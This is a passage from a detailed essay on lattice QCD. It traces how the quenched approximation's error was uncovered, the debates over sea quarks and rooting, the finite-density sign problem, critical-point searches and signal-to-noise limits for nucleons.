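From 1981 to the late 1990s, most calculations of hadron masses used the quenched approximation, which leaves out the quark determinant. Progress in quenched calculations came mostly from faster machines, because they gained little from the algorithms that later made the determinant practical to compute. The results agreed with experiment as long as their uncertainties were large, and physicists took nearly twenty years to find out how large the approximation's error was.

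### What quenching leaves out

In the full theory with three light quarks, a gluon field U has the weight

(det D_l)² × det D_s × exp(−S(U))

where D_l is the Dirac operator for the up and down quarks, taken to have equal mass, and D_s is the one for the strange quark. Quenching replaces the determinants with a constant, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of every average. The program still solves the Dirac equation during measurement, so the valence quarks, which make up the hadron under study, move through the gluon field as before. But the sea quarks, the pairs that appear and disappear in the vacuum, no longer affect the field. Giving them infinite mass would have the same effect.

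The quenched spectrum took a year to compute on IBM's GF11 computer. Full QCD, which includes sea quarks, needs at least a hundred times as much computing, so the same calculation would have taken a century or more.

Physicists had reason to expect a modest error. Sea quarks partly screen colour charges, much as the molecules of an insulator screen electric charges, and the amount of screening depends on distance. Butler, Chen and colleagues, in *Hadron Mass Predictions of the Valence Approximation to Lattice QCD*, describe quenching as replacing this varying amount with a fixed one. Changing the coupling can compensate for a fixed amount of screening, and physicists already adjust the coupling to match one measured quantity. Other quantities that depend on similar distances should then come out roughly right.

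Physicists could not tell from quenched simulations alone how large the error from quenching was. They can estimate the other main errors by making the grid finer, the box larger or the quarks lighter and seeing how the result changes. The equivalent test for quenching would be to lower the mass of the sea quarks from infinity, but that means simulating full QCD. Taking the other three limits perfectly would give the exact answer of the quenched theory, and nothing in the extrapolations would show that it was the wrong theory. The only practical test was to compare the results with experiment.

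### GF11: agreement within the errors

Butler and colleagues, Weingarten's group at IBM, knew of no earlier systematic attempt to take all three limits for hadron masses. They used grids of 16³ × 32, 24³ × 36 and 30 × 32² × 40 points, and chose the spacings to keep the box about 2.3 fm wide. Between 384 and 480 of GF11's processors ran at a combined 5 to 7 gigaflops, and each grid provided a little over 200 configurations. The lightest quarks gave a pion-to-rho mass ratio of about 0.5, and the group extrapolated linearly from there to the real value of 0.18. They corrected for the box size using a fourth grid with the coarsest of the three spacings and a wider box.

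The group used the same straight lines to estimate the masses of hadrons that combine strange and light quarks, which it did not simulate. The K* meson, for example, contains one strange and one light quark, so its mass should equal that of a rho-like meson whose two quarks each have the average of the strange and light quark masses.

All eight calculated mass ratios were within 6 per cent of experiment, and none was off by more than 1.6 times its statistical error. Butler and colleagues took this as quantitative confirmation of both QCD and the quenched approximation. They thought the approximation was unlikely to match experiment for eight ratios and still differ significantly from full QCD.

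This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the eight ratios are not independent. On the straight-line assumption, a starting value and a slope fix the masses of a whole family of hadrons. The slope is the extra mass from replacing a light quark with a strange one. In the longer paper, *Hadron Masses from the Valence Approximation to Lattice QCD*, the group also expressed its results as five such numbers, and the slopes had statistical errors of up to 22 per cent. One of the eight ratios also depended heavily on the correction for box size, which moved it from 4.0 standard deviations from experiment to 1.6, partly by increasing its error by more than half.

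### CP-PACS: smaller errors and a clear disagreement

The CP-PACS collaboration set out to find where quenching failed. In *CP-PACS Result for the Quenched Light Hadron Spectrum*, Aoki, Boyd and colleagues called greater accuracy the "next, and final, step within quenched QCD", because it would reveal any deviations from experiment. The collaboration used four lattice spacings between 0.1 and 0.05 fm, a box about 3 fm wide and grids of up to 64³ × 112 points. It simulated strange hadrons directly and used pion-to-rho mass ratios as low as 0.4. In a test at 0.3, the fluctuations became too large, and that one quark mass would have needed more computer time than the other five together.

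The table compares both groups' calculated masses with experiment, using the final figures in Aoki, Boyd and colleagues, *Quenched Light Hadron Spectrum*. The numbers in brackets are statistical errors. Each calculation needs one measured mass to set the strange quark's mass. GF11 used the kaon, which contains a strange and a light quark, while CP-PACS tried both the kaon and the phi, which contains a strange quark and its antiquark.

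| Hadron | GF11, kaon as input | CP-PACS, kaon as input | CP-PACS, phi as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaon | input | input | +11.2% (2.0) |
| K* | +0.3% (1.4) | −4.2% (1.0) | −0.8% (0.3) |
| Phi | +0.5% (2.4) | −6.1% (1.3) | input |
| Nucleon | −0.2% (8.6) | −6.6% (2.7) | −6.6% (2.7) |
| Delta (no strange quarks) | −0.6% (6.9) | +2.0% (2.8) | +2.0% (2.8) |
| Sigma* (one) | +1.0% (4.2) | −1.8% (2.1) | +0.3% (1.7) |
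| Xi* (two) | +3.4% (3.4) | −4.7% (1.7) | −1.0% (1.0) |
| Omega (three) | +5.6% (4.5) | −6.7% (1.4) | −1.5% (0.6) |

With the kaon as input, most of the CP-PACS masses are too low. The statistically largest discrepancy is nearly seven standard deviations, for a baryon called the Xi. Each strange quark also adds too little mass, so the steps from Delta to Omega are about 30 per cent too small on average. These steps correspond to the slopes that GF11 had measured least accurately.

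Using the phi as input instead of the kaon improves most of the baryons but makes the kaon 11 per cent too heavy. The final analysis in Aoki, Boyd and colleagues (2002), *Light Hadron Spectrum and Quark Masses from Quenched Lattice QCD*, gives a strange-quark mass of 114 MeV from the kaon and 142 MeV from the phi, in the usual convention for quoting quark masses. Since nature has only one strange-quark mass, the disagreement shows that the theory is wrong, even to someone who does not know the true value. But detecting it requires two measured hadron masses and errors small enough to distinguish 114 MeV from 142 MeV.

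The CP-PACS nucleon mass also disagreed with another quenched result. CP-PACS obtained 878(25) MeV with Wilson quarks, while MILC, an American collaboration, had obtained 964(35) MeV with staggered quarks. The two types of quark should give the same mass at zero lattice spacing. Aoki and colleagues ruled out box size and the extrapolation in quark mass as causes, thought the extrapolation in spacing was an unlikely cause, and left the question open. The strange mesons are therefore better evidence against quenching than the nucleon is.

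### Why GF11 had agreed

GF11's uncertainty of 8.6 per cent on the nucleon mass was too large to reveal a deviation of 6.6 per cent. The straight-line extrapolation also helped hide the deviation. The nucleon mass curves downwards at small quark masses, so a straight line overestimates it, and this partly cancelled the error from quenching. Aoki and colleagues saw the curve only when they reached a pion-to-rho ratio of 0.4. A straight line through their heavier points gave a higher nucleon mass, consistent with earlier work.

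The mesons need a different explanation, since GF11's errors for the K* and phi were small enough to make deviations of 4 and 6 per cent noticeable. Aoki and colleagues traced the difference to GF11's coarsest grid, where both masses were low and made the extrapolation to zero spacing too steep. With GF11's own data from the wider box at the same spacing, the result would have agreed with CP-PACS. Butler's group had attributed the difference between the two boxes' results to box size. CP-PACS doubted this because, at finer spacings, its masses in a 3 fm box matched GF11's in a 2.3 fm box. It suspected that Butler's group had underestimated the errors on the coarsest grid.

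So agreement at the 10 per cent level could not validate an approximation whose error was up to about 10 per cent. More computing helped to reveal the error but could not remove it. Repeating the CP-PACS calculation with a hundred times as many configurations would have reduced the statistical error on the nucleon mass from 2.7 to 0.27 per cent, but the mass would still have been about 7 per cent too low.

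### The case for quenched work

The error was small for an approximation that discards all the sea quarks. Iwasaki noted in *The CP-PACS Project and Lattice QCD Results* that it was about as large as physicists had expected, and the review *Lattice Gauge Theory* concluded that the approximation "works surprisingly well". Full QCD was also not a realistic alternative for the spectrum in 1993, because it needed about a hundred times as much computing.

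Besides calculating the masses, Butler and colleagues aimed to develop methods for taking the same three limits in full QCD. They also improved their solvers. Preconditioning made the solver three times faster for the lightest quarks, and a different iterative method gave another factor of two on the finest grid. By the end they could have repeated the year's work in less than four months.

The quenched work also trained people. All fifteen physicists who wrote the CP-PACS letter on the quenched spectrum were among the eighteen who published the collaboration's first quark masses with dynamical quarks. They reused the same computer and much of the analysis, and they measured the effect of sea quarks by comparing against their quenched results.

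### Adding two sea quarks

In *Dynamical Quark Effects on Light Quark Masses*, Ali Khan, Aoki and colleagues (2000) included the up and down quarks in the sea and left only the strange quark quenched. To make this computationally feasible, they used improved actions, which allowed lattice spacings of 0.22 to 0.11 fm, and fairly heavy sea quarks, with pion-to-rho mass ratios of 0.8 to 0.6. They also ran new quenched simulations with the same improved actions, so the sea quarks were the main difference between the two sets of results.

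| Strange-quark mass | Kaon as input | Phi as input |
|---|---|---|
| Quenched, improved action | 110 MeV | 132 MeV |
| Two dynamical quarks | 88 MeV | 90 MeV |

The two inputs now agreed, and the meson masses moved closer to experiment. *Light Hadron Spectroscopy with Two Flavors of Dynamical Quarks on the Lattice* reports that the deviation fell from 2.6 to 0.7 per cent for the K* and from 4.1 to 1.3 per cent for the phi, with uncertainties of one to two per cent on the new values.

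The quenched approximation had produced much larger errors in the quark masses than in the hadron masses. With the phi meson's mass as input, the quenched strange-quark mass was nearly 50 per cent higher than the new value, although no hadron mass had been wrong by much more than 11 per cent. Nobody can measure a quark's mass directly, so no experiment could have exposed this error. An approximation that is accurate to 10 per cent for quantities that can be checked may be much less accurate for others.

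The nucleon had been about 7 per cent too light in the quenched calculation, but was now 10 per cent too heavy, and the Delta was 13 per cent too heavy. Baryons with more strange quarks agreed better with experiment, which made the group suspect that its 2.5 fm box was too small for hadrons made of light quarks. *Light quark masses*, a status report from 2000, accepted the CP-PACS quark masses as the best available from lattice QCD, but warned that the effect of the sea quarks was surprisingly large and that the extrapolation started from heavy sea quarks.

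### Three sea quarks and the fourth root

In *High-Precision Lattice QCD Confronts Experiment* (2003; journal publication 2004), Davies, Follana and colleagues also included the strange quark in the sea. They used improved staggered quarks, which they estimated to be 50 to 1,000 times more efficient than alternatives of similar accuracy. Their lightest up and down quarks were still three times too heavy. They adjusted five parameters (four quark masses and the coupling) to match five measured quantities, then calculated nine others. With sea quarks, all nine agreed with experiment to within errors of 3 per cent or less. Without them, some were off by 10 to 15 per cent, and other choices of input could raise this to 20 to 30 per cent.

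Davies and colleagues also showed directly why quenched results depend on the input. The coupling falls with energy at a rate roughly proportional to 11 − 2n/3, where n is the number of light sea quarks, so it falls faster with none (11) than with three (9). A quenched coupling that is right at one energy is therefore wrong at others. They set the lattice spacing in two ways, each using a different energy gap in the upsilon, a heavy meson. Without sea quarks, the two choices gave couplings of 0.177 and 0.168, which are ten standard deviations apart and both at least a quarter below the physical value. With three sea quarks on the finer grid, they gave 0.238 and 0.236.

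The choice of test quantities limits what the agreement proves. The group left out unstable particles such as the rho, whose decay products can reach the edges of the box. The nucleon was also not among the nine quantities, because the group said that calculations for baryons without strange quarks were not yet under control. *The Physics of Charm*, a review of experimental results, pointed out that the nine quantities had already been measured when the group calculated them.

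The main dispute was over the staggered quarks. These come in four copies, so the determinant counts each sea quark four times. Davies and colleagues replaced it with its fourth root, a step known as rooting. If the four copies were identical and independent, the determinant would be the fourth power of a single quark's determinant, and the root would be exact. But at nonzero spacing, gluons can turn one copy into another, and the rooted determinant need not correspond to any quark that interacts only with its near neighbours. The usual argument that different grids lead to the same theory at zero spacing relies partly on this kind of locality.

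Davies and colleagues called these nonlocal effects "potentially worrisome", but they had reasons for confidence. Perturbation theory was correct to all orders, and the interactions that mix the copies shrink with the square of the lattice spacing. They accepted that going further required tests outside perturbation theory, and offered their nine comparisons as such tests. *The Physics of Charm* describes the agreement as dramatic but adds that the method had met "strong criticism". Durr and Fodor (2010) still wrote of the method's "open questions" in *Lattice QCD at the physical point*.

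The group used agreement with experiment to justify a doubtful step, as the GF11 group had. Its case was stronger because the errors were smaller, the quantities were more varied, and quenched calculations clearly failed the same test. But agreement to 3 per cent cannot exclude a rooting error of 1 per cent, or a larger one in a quantity nobody has measured. An independent check required a quark formulation that does not need rooting.

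### The full spectrum with Wilson quarks

Durr and Fodor credit better algorithms with making such a check possible. In 2008 the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal collaboration (BMW) published a light hadron spectrum from improved Wilson quarks, with up, down and strange quarks in the sea. *Light Hadron Masses and Decay Constants* (2009) describes the calculation's three lattice spacings and its pion masses, which ran from 650 MeV down to 190 MeV. The extrapolation to the real pion mass of about 135 MeV was much shorter than GF11's or CP-PACS's. The masses, this time including the nucleon's, agreed with experiment within their errors, and the calculation used neither quenching nor rooting.

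This agreement means that the case for lattice QCD no longer depends on rooting, although it does not settle whether rooting is correct in principle. By 2010 BMW had also calculated the light quark masses to better than 2 per cent, whereas in the quenched approximation the choice of input alone had changed the strange-quark mass by about a quarter.

### The difference between a neutron and a proton

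These calculations still gave the up and down quarks the same mass and left out electromagnetism, so the neutron and the proton had the same mass. Butler and colleagues had justified equal quark masses in 1994 by pointing out that the differences this ignored were generally smaller than their statistical errors. The neutron is only 1.29 MeV heavier than the proton, about 0.14 per cent of either's mass. GF11's error on the nucleon mass was about sixty times that difference.

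The neutron contains two down quarks and one up quark, while the proton contains two up quarks and one down. The down quark is heavier, which makes the neutron heavier, but the proton's electric charge adds energy that partly offsets the difference. Borsanyi, Durr and colleagues (2014) therefore simulated electromagnetism together with QCD in *Ab initio calculation of the neutron-proton mass difference*.

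*The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe -- and Others* (2019) calls the mass difference notoriously difficult to calculate, and uses their estimates of the two contributions to work out what would happen if the quark masses were different. If the strength of electromagnetism stayed the same, the gap between the down and up quark masses could shrink by only about a factor of two before protons began to capture electrons and turn into neutrons.

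The small difference between the neutron and proton masses is much harder to calculate precisely than the masses themselves. *The neutron-proton mass difference* (Romiti, 2022), a separate calculation, obtained 1.73(69) MeV by expanding to first order in the strength of electromagnetism and in the difference between the quark masses. The error is only about 0.07 per cent of the nucleon's mass, far smaller than the error on any mass in the quenched spectra. But it is 40 per cent of the difference itself, so agreement with the measured 1.29 MeV is still a weak test.

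## The sign problem, where cost grows exponentially with volume

Physicists would like to use QCD to calculate the pressure of matter in a neutron star, where gravity packs neutrons and protons together at several times the density of an atomic nucleus. The usual sampling methods fail because dense matter contains more quarks than antiquarks. This makes the quark determinant a complex number, which a program cannot use as a probability. Physicists call this the sign problem. The computation needed to get past the Berlin Wall grew as a power of the quark mass and the grid size, but with a sign problem it grows exponentially with the volume.

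### Why the determinant becomes complex

A grid with N_t points in imaginary time and spacing a describes matter at temperature T = 1/(N_t a), so a shorter grid describes hotter matter. The baryon chemical potential, μ_B, controls the density. A state with energy E and B more baryons than antibaryons has the statistical weight exp(−(E − μ_B B)/T), so raising μ_B favours states with larger B. Each quark counts as a third of a baryon, so its chemical potential is μ = μ_B/3.

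On the grid, the chemical potential multiplies each quark step forward in time by exp(aμ) and each step backward by exp(−aμ). The determinant combines contributions from closed quark paths. A path that runs forward through the whole time extent and closes on itself contributes P exp(μ/T), where P is a complex number that depends on the link matrices along the path. The same path in reverse contributes P* exp(−μ/T), where P* is the complex conjugate of P. The imaginary parts of these two contributions cancel at μ = 0, but at any other real μ their sum has an imaginary part of 2 sinh(μ/T) Im P.

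Averaging over all gluon fields removes the determinant's imaginary part, because every field has a partner with the complex conjugate determinant. But the real parts can be positive or negative, and they largely cancel.

### The average phase and the number of samples

A program can still sample gluon fields with the absolute value of the weight and put the phase, e^(iθ), into the quantity it averages. This method, reweighting, uses the identity

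⟨O⟩ = ⟨O e^(iθ)⟩_pq / ⟨e^(iθ)⟩_pq

where "pq" stands for phase-quenched, meaning that the program ignored the phase when it generated the ensemble. The identity is exact, but the denominator is usually tiny. It equals the sum of all the weights with their phases, Z, divided by the sum without them, Z_pq. Each sum has the form exp(−Vf/T), where V is the volume of the box and f is the free energy per unit volume. The average phase is therefore

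⟨e^(iθ)⟩_pq = Z / Z_pq = exp(−V Δf / T)

where Δf is the difference between the two free energy densities. It can't be negative, because dropping the phases can only increase the sum. *Developments in lattice QCD for matter at high temperature and density* (2013) points out that the exponential is unavoidable, since free energy is proportional to volume.

Each sample contributes a number of size one to this average, so N independent samples leave a statistical error of about 1/√N. For a relative error ε, that error must be no larger than ε times the average phase, which requires

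N ≈ (1/ε²) exp(2V Δf / T)

If the average phase is exp(−5), or about 0.007, then 10 per cent accuracy requires 100 × exp(10), or about 2 million, independent samples. Doubling the volume squares the average phase, to exp(−10), and raises the number of samples to about 50 billion. Tripling the original volume raises it to about 10¹⁵. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the volume if Δf stays the same, so cold matter is especially hard to simulate.

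A computer a thousand times faster could produce 2 billion samples instead of 2 million. Physicists could then measure an average phase as small as about exp(−8.5), which corresponds to only 70 per cent more volume, or somewhat less because each sample takes more work on a larger grid. Under the Berlin formula, the same computer could make the box four times as long in each direction, with about 60 times the volume. Physicists have the equations for dense matter, but extra computing power hardly brings them closer to the answer, so the problem fits the definition of compute-bound poorly.

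More efficient sampling helps little, for the same reason. *New approach to lattice QCD at finite density* (2021) describes an alternative that samples with the absolute value of the determinant's real part, so that only a plus or minus sign remains. When the sign problem is severe, this reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about 2.5. In the example above, that would allow a box with 9 per cent more volume.

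Reweighting works on small grids. *Finite size scaling study of N_f=4 finite density QCD on the lattice* (2013) reports that the average phase moved towards zero as the volume grew but stayed distinguishable from zero on every grid studied. One comparison used a grid of 8³ × 4 points, fewer than Hamber and Parisi used in 1981.

The size of Δf has a physical explanation. *Two-Flavor Lattice QCD with a Finite Density of Heavy Quarks* (2015) explains that, with two types of quark of equal mass, ignoring the phase amounts to giving the up and down quarks opposite chemical potentials. At zero temperature, this system fills with pions once μ exceeds half the pion mass, about 70 MeV. Ordinary nuclear matter appears only when μ_B is close to the nucleon mass, at a μ of about 310 MeV. Between these values of μ, the correct answer is empty space, but the program samples gluon fields typical of a dense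 gas of pions, and the phases have to cancel every effect of the pions. Physicists call this the Silver Blaze problem, after the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog does nothing in the night. A milder form of the same mismatch between pions and nucleons makes nucleon correlation functions noisy even at zero density.

### What Troyer and Wiese proved

The sign problem also affects simulations of electrons in solids, where exchanging two electrons changes the sign of a contribution. In *Computational complexity and fundamental limitations to fermionic quantum Monte Carlo simulations* (2005), Matthias Troyer and Uwe-Jens Wiese proved that finding a general solution is NP-hard. They defined a solution as an algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the number of particles and of the inverse temperature, for any system that would be that easy to simulate without the signs.

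NP is a class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, though it may not be able to find them quickly. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, including the travelling salesman problem. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

The proof starts from a spin glass, a three-dimensional grid of magnets that each point up or down. Some neighbouring pairs have lower energy when aligned and others when opposed, so no arrangement puts every pair in its lower-energy state. Deciding whether any arrangement has an energy below a given bound is among the hardest problems in NP. The average energy at a low enough temperature would give the answer. N magnets have 2^N arrangements, so the temperature has to fall roughly as 1/N to keep the many high-energy arrangements from outweighing a single low-energy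 one.

Troyer and Wiese then rewrote the spin glass as a quantum system, with the magnets pointing along a different axis. In this form, the mix of aligning and opposing pairs becomes a mix of positive and negative weights. Ignoring the signs leaves a magnet in which every pair has lower energy when aligned, and fast algorithms already exist for that case. All the difficulty therefore comes from the signs, and a general solution to the sign problem would solve the spin glass.

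If P ≠ NP, as is usually believed, this rules out a general solution but not a solution for a particular theory. Troyer and Wiese mention models in which a simple change of variables makes all the weights positive. In others, the meron-cluster algorithm groups the particles so that the cancelling contributions can be removed exactly. According to *Electronic structure quantum Monte Carlo* (2010), symmetry removes the problem in the half-filled Hubbard model, a standard model of electrons in a solid. *On the Fermion Sign Problem in Imaginary-Time Projection Continuum Quantum Monte Carlo* (2016) says no criterion is known for telling the hard systems from the easy ones.

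No one knows whether QCD is one of the hard systems. A spin glass has a separate adjustable coupling for every pair of neighbours, so one can encode an arbitrary puzzle in it. QCD has only a few parameters, which are the same everywhere on the grid, so the hardness proof for spin glasses does not carry over directly. But no one has found a change of variables that removes the sign problem in QCD.

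### Expansions from where sampling works

Two common methods avoid sampling at real chemical potential altogether. The first is a Taylor expansion of the pressure p around zero density:

p/T⁴ = c₀ + c₂(μ_B/T)² + c₄(μ_B/T)⁴ + …

The coefficients are averages over ordinary ensembles with μ_B = 0. Odd powers are absent because exchanging matter and antimatter does not change the pressure. Physicists have computed coefficients up to the eighth power, but each one takes more effort than the last because it is a small difference between large, noisy terms. The series also fails beyond the nearest singularity in the complex plane, such as a phase transition. Similarly, the function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x, but its Taylor series around x = 0 fails beyond x = 1 because the function is infinite at x = i.

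The other method uses an imaginary chemical potential. If μ = iν, the factors for forward and backward paths become exp(iν/T) and exp(−iν/T). These contributions are again complex conjugates, so the determinant is real and hybrid Monte Carlo works. Only even powers of μ_B appear, so physicists can measure results at negative μ_B² and extrapolate to positive μ_B². The extrapolation depends on the function they choose to fit. Simulating beyond μ_B/T = iπ adds no information because the results repeat.

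*Lattice QCD constraints on the critical point* (Borsányi, Fodor and colleagues, 2025) reports that these methods and reweighting have produced results up to about μ_B = 3.5 T. That range covers much of the matter created in high-energy collisions of heavy nuclei. In a neutron star, μ_B is above 900 MeV and the temperature is usually below 1 MeV, so μ_B/T is several hundred times too large for these techniques.

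### Sampling with complex variables

Complex Langevin and Lefschetz thimbles try to handle the complex weight directly. In an ordinary Langevin simulation, each variable moves under random noise and a drift force equal to the slope of the logarithm of the weight. A complex weight makes the drift complex, so the variables leave their original range of values. The link matrices, for instance, leave the group SU(3). Under certain conditions, averages along this path equal the correct ones, and the program never needs to treat the weight as a probability.

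The conditions can fail without any obvious sign. Ding (2026) describes the usual check in *Lattice QCD at finite temperature and density*, a review from the field's annual conference. If very large drift forces are exponentially rare, the result may be right, but if their probability falls off more slowly, it may be wrong. A simulation can pass this test and still converge to the wrong answer, so physicists combine several tests. One group simulated four types of quark on a 24³ × 12 grid, used the drift test to map where the method is valid, and found that it broke down near the transition to hot quark matter.

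The thimble method changes the path of integration. A one-variable example shows the idea:

∫ exp(−x²/2 + ikx) dx = exp(−k²/2) ∫ exp(−y²/2) dy, with y = x − ik

The left-hand integrand oscillates along the real axis. Sampling x from the Gaussian and averaging the phase e^(ikx) gives exp(−k²/2), which for k = 3.16 is the exp(−5) of the earlier example. Moving the path up by ik in the complex plane removes the oscillation and therefore the sign problem. A Lefschetz thimble is the equivalent surface for a more complicated integral, on which the phase of the weight is constant.

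For a realistic theory, a program has to find these curved surfaces numerically in a space with a huge number of dimensions. There may be many surfaces, with different phases that can cancel one another, and the curvature of each surface adds another phase. The computation needed to account for the curvature also grows steeply with the number of variables. Ding mentions a newer version, worldvolume hybrid Monte Carlo, which samples a family of related surfaces. Ding also mentions attempts to train neural networks called diffusion models for the same purpose. These have so far handled simple cases such as SU(2) in two dimensions.

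Nagata (2021) reviewed these methods in *Finite-density lattice QCD and sign problem* and warned that "all of them have pitfalls" that produce unphysical results. A method that is correct in principle can fail in practice, and it is often hard to tell when this has happened. Physicists faced a similar difficulty with the quenched approximation, but they could check those results against measured hadron masses. They have far fewer measurements for dense matter.

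### The search for the critical point

At zero density, matter changes gradually from hadrons into a plasma of quarks and gluons at about 156 MeV. Many models predict that at higher density the change becomes abrupt, like water boiling. The abrupt transition would begin at a critical point, a particular combination of temperature and chemical potential. Experiments at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York have looked for this point by varying the collision energy. Sorensen (2026), in *QCD phase structure at high baryon density*, writes that it is still unknown whether the critical point exists.

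Borsányi and colleagues searched for it with simulations at imaginary chemical potential. Entropy density normally rises with temperature, but at an abrupt transition it jumps, so several values are possible at the same temperature. For each of many entropy densities, they found the temperature at which matter has that value at each imaginary μ_B, then extrapolated the resulting curve to real μ_B. If two curves met, matter would have two possible entropy densities at the same temperature and chemical potential, which would indicate an abrupt transition.

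The curves were almost straight lines as functions of μ_B², and the group allowed for a slight bend by fitting

T = (T₀ + a μ_B²) / (1 + b μ_B²)

where T₀ is the temperature of the curve at zero density and a and b are fitted numbers. They combined 192 versions of the analysis, which differed in the extrapolation to zero lattice spacing and in the interpolation between curves. The result excludes a critical point below μ_B = 450 MeV at the two-standard-deviation level, leaving a probability of about 2 per cent. To get this figure, the group also used experimental information about the temperatures at which hadrons stop reacting after a collision. Some of the 192 versions did contain a critical point, but the combined errors were too large to locate it or to show that it exists.

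Lacey (2026), in *Comment on "Lattice QCD constraints on the critical point"*, objects that the extrapolation relies on a particular function that may not be valid near a critical point. He also argues that fluctuations are a more sensitive test than entropy. His first objection identifies a real limit of the method, because the data constrain the function only at imaginary μ_B, and averaging over 192 versions does not test an assumption they share. Still, for a critical point to lie far below 450 MeV, the nearly straight curves would have to bend quite suddenly.

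Another approach uses Lee-Yang zeros, the complex values of μ_B at which the sum of all the weights is zero. As the temperature approaches a critical point, the nearest zeros move towards the real axis. Physicists locate these zeros at higher temperatures, where they can run simulations, and extrapolate to the temperature at which the imaginary part would reach zero. The table compares estimates that Ding collected.

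| Method | Temperature (MeV) | μ_B (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Lee-Yang, Bielefeld and Parma groups | 105 (+8, −18) | 422 (+80, −35) |
| Lee-Yang, with Taylor coefficients | about 100 | about 580 |
| Entropy curves, earlier version | 114 ± 7 | 602 ± 62 |
| Functional methods (approximate equations for QCD, checked against lattice results) | 105–115 | 600–650 |
| Lee-Yang, Wuppertal and Budapest groups | 56 (+6, −8) | not given |

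The methods behind the first four rows share some lattice results, so their apparent agreement is not fully independent. The first row's central value falls in the range that Borsányi and colleagues exclude, though its upper error bar extends beyond that range. The value in the last row is much lower, and this best fit may not mean much. The groups give an 84 per cent probability that the critical point either lies below 103 MeV or does not exist. Ding notes that the data typically cover only temperatures above 120 to 130 MeV, so the answer depends on how one models the movement of the zeros at lower temperatures.

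Tests in a simpler theory support the principle. Wada, Kovács and colleagues (2026), in *Lee-Yang zeros and edge singularity in a mean-field approach*, tested the Lee-Yang methods on a model whose critical point they could find by other means. The methods located the point, but accuracy required careful corrections for the system's finite size. *QCD Chiral Crossover Line from Lee-Yang Edge Singularities* (2026) applies zeros from lattice simulations to an easier problem, the slope of the gradual transition at small μ_B, and gets a result consistent with earlier calculations.

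The critical point's temperature also has an upper limit. If the up and down quarks had no mass, the transition at zero density would occur at about 132 MeV, and theoretical arguments place the real critical point below that. *QCD Critical Point* (2026) gives the limit as 134 MeV. Ding lowers it to about 125 MeV, for a chemical potential of twice the temperature, by including the fall in transition temperature as density rises. Together with the bound on μ_B, this leaves a region that Sorensen's survey of predictions also favours, with μ_B between 500 and 700 MeV and temperatures between 80 and 120 MeV.

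Collision experiments cannot easily settle the question. Sorensen explains that collisions produce a small, short-lived system that may never reach equilibrium, and that these conditions change the fluctuations physicists look for. One recent analysis of collision data found the pattern expected near a critical point, at a location consistent with the predictions, but also showed that systems without a critical point can produce such a pattern.

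### A bound from matter made of pions

The phase-quenched theory is useful in its own right because it describes isospin-dense matter, which has an excess of up quarks and down antiquarks and consists of pions at low temperature. The two determinants in the theory's weight are complex conjugates, so their product, |det D|², is never negative and there is no sign problem.

In *QCD constraints on isospin-dense matter and the nuclear equation of state* (2024), Abbott, Detmold and colleagues calculated the energy of systems of up to 6,144 pions. They used four ensembles with no chemical potential, on grids of up to 96³ × 192 points, with two lattice spacings and pion masses between 125 and 169 MeV. In the largest box, 6,144 pions have a density of about 20 per cubic femtometre, more than a hundred times the density of nucleons in a nucleus. The maximum is 6,144 because the 512 source points,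 with twelve spin and colour components each, provide that many quark states, and no two identical quarks can share a state.

Writing out every way of pairing thousands of quarks with thousands of antiquarks would be hopeless, but the group had earlier found an algebraic method that avoids it. From the energies E_n they formed the sum

Z ≈ Σ exp(−(E_n − μ_I n)/T)

over the number of pions n, where μ_I is the isospin chemical potential. The pressure and the speed of sound follow from it.

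The reweighting formula relates nuclear matter to isospin-dense matter through the ratio Z/Z_pq. This ratio is an average of phases, so it cannot exceed one. Since pressure increases with the logarithm of Z, the pressure of nuclear matter at a given μ_B cannot exceed that of isospin-dense matter at μ_I = 2μ_B/3. The bound holds at every density and does not depend on a model of nuclear forces.

The constraint is also weak at present. Abbott and colleagues found that it does not significantly narrow the range of existing equations of state, which relate the pressure of nuclear matter to its density. It applies to matter with equal numbers of protons and neutrons, while a neutron star is mostly neutrons. The calculated speed of sound may have more influence on models of neutron stars. Some of these models limit its square to one-third of the speed of light squared, the value for a gas of massless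 particles. Isospin-dense matter exceeds this limit over a wide range of μ_I, so the limit is not a general rule of QCD. Krieg and colleagues list the calculation among the early lattice results from the exascale computer Frontier.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer could avoid the sign problem because it wouldn't need to sample. Its qubits hold complex amplitudes, so positive and negative contributions can cancel inside the machine instead of in an average over samples. The program would also work in ordinary time, so physicists could follow a collision as it happens. The grid would then need only the three dimensions of space, but each link would need its own qubits. A 10³ grid has 3,000 links with eight real numbers each. Storing each number with only three qubits would take 72,000 qubits, not counting those needed for quarks or the many more needed for error correction.

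Experiments on quantum computers have so far simulated much simpler theories than QCD, such as the Schwinger model that Hasenbusch used to test his algorithm. Krieg and colleagues still class quantum computers as exotic and emerging hardware, though they mention that a future JUPITER module may include one.

Even a large, reliable quantum computer might not solve the sign problem in general. Troyer and Wiese noted that it was unclear whether such a machine could solve the hardest problems in NP, and that some quantum systems take exponentially long to reach their lowest-energy state. In his preface to Nagata's review, the physicist Sinya Aoki also doubted that quantum computers would necessarily solve QCD's sign problem.

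## Noise and slow sampling, the other barriers

At zero density the weights are positive and hybrid Monte Carlo works, but two other problems limit what physicists can calculate. A nucleon's signal fades into noise as the time separation grows. On fine grids, the gluon field changes so slowly from one sample to the next that even a long run produces few independent samples.

### Why a nucleon's signal fades

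A nucleon's correlation function, the ensemble average of a number c(t) built from three quark propagators, falls as exp(−m_N t), where m_N is the nucleon mass. Giorgio Parisi and Peter Lepage worked out in the 1980s how the statistical error behaves. It depends on the average of |c(t)|², which contains three quark propagators and three antiquark propagators. These can pair up into three pions, the lightest combination available, so the average of the square falls only as exp(−3m_π t). The error is the square root of this, divided by the square root of the number of samples N. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

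signal / noise ≈ √N exp(−(m_N − (3/2)m_π) t)

With a nucleon of 939 MeV and a pion of 135 MeV, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of about 42 for each additional femtometre of time (the time light takes to travel that distance), so keeping the same accuracy takes 42², or roughly 1,700, times as many samples. A computer a thousand times faster would extend the signal by only about 0.9 femtometres.

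This is tolerable for a single nucleon. The gap between the lightest state and the next is roughly twice the pion mass, so the heavier states die away within 1 to 2 fm (Bulava, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Di-nucleons do not form bound states at heavy pion mass*).

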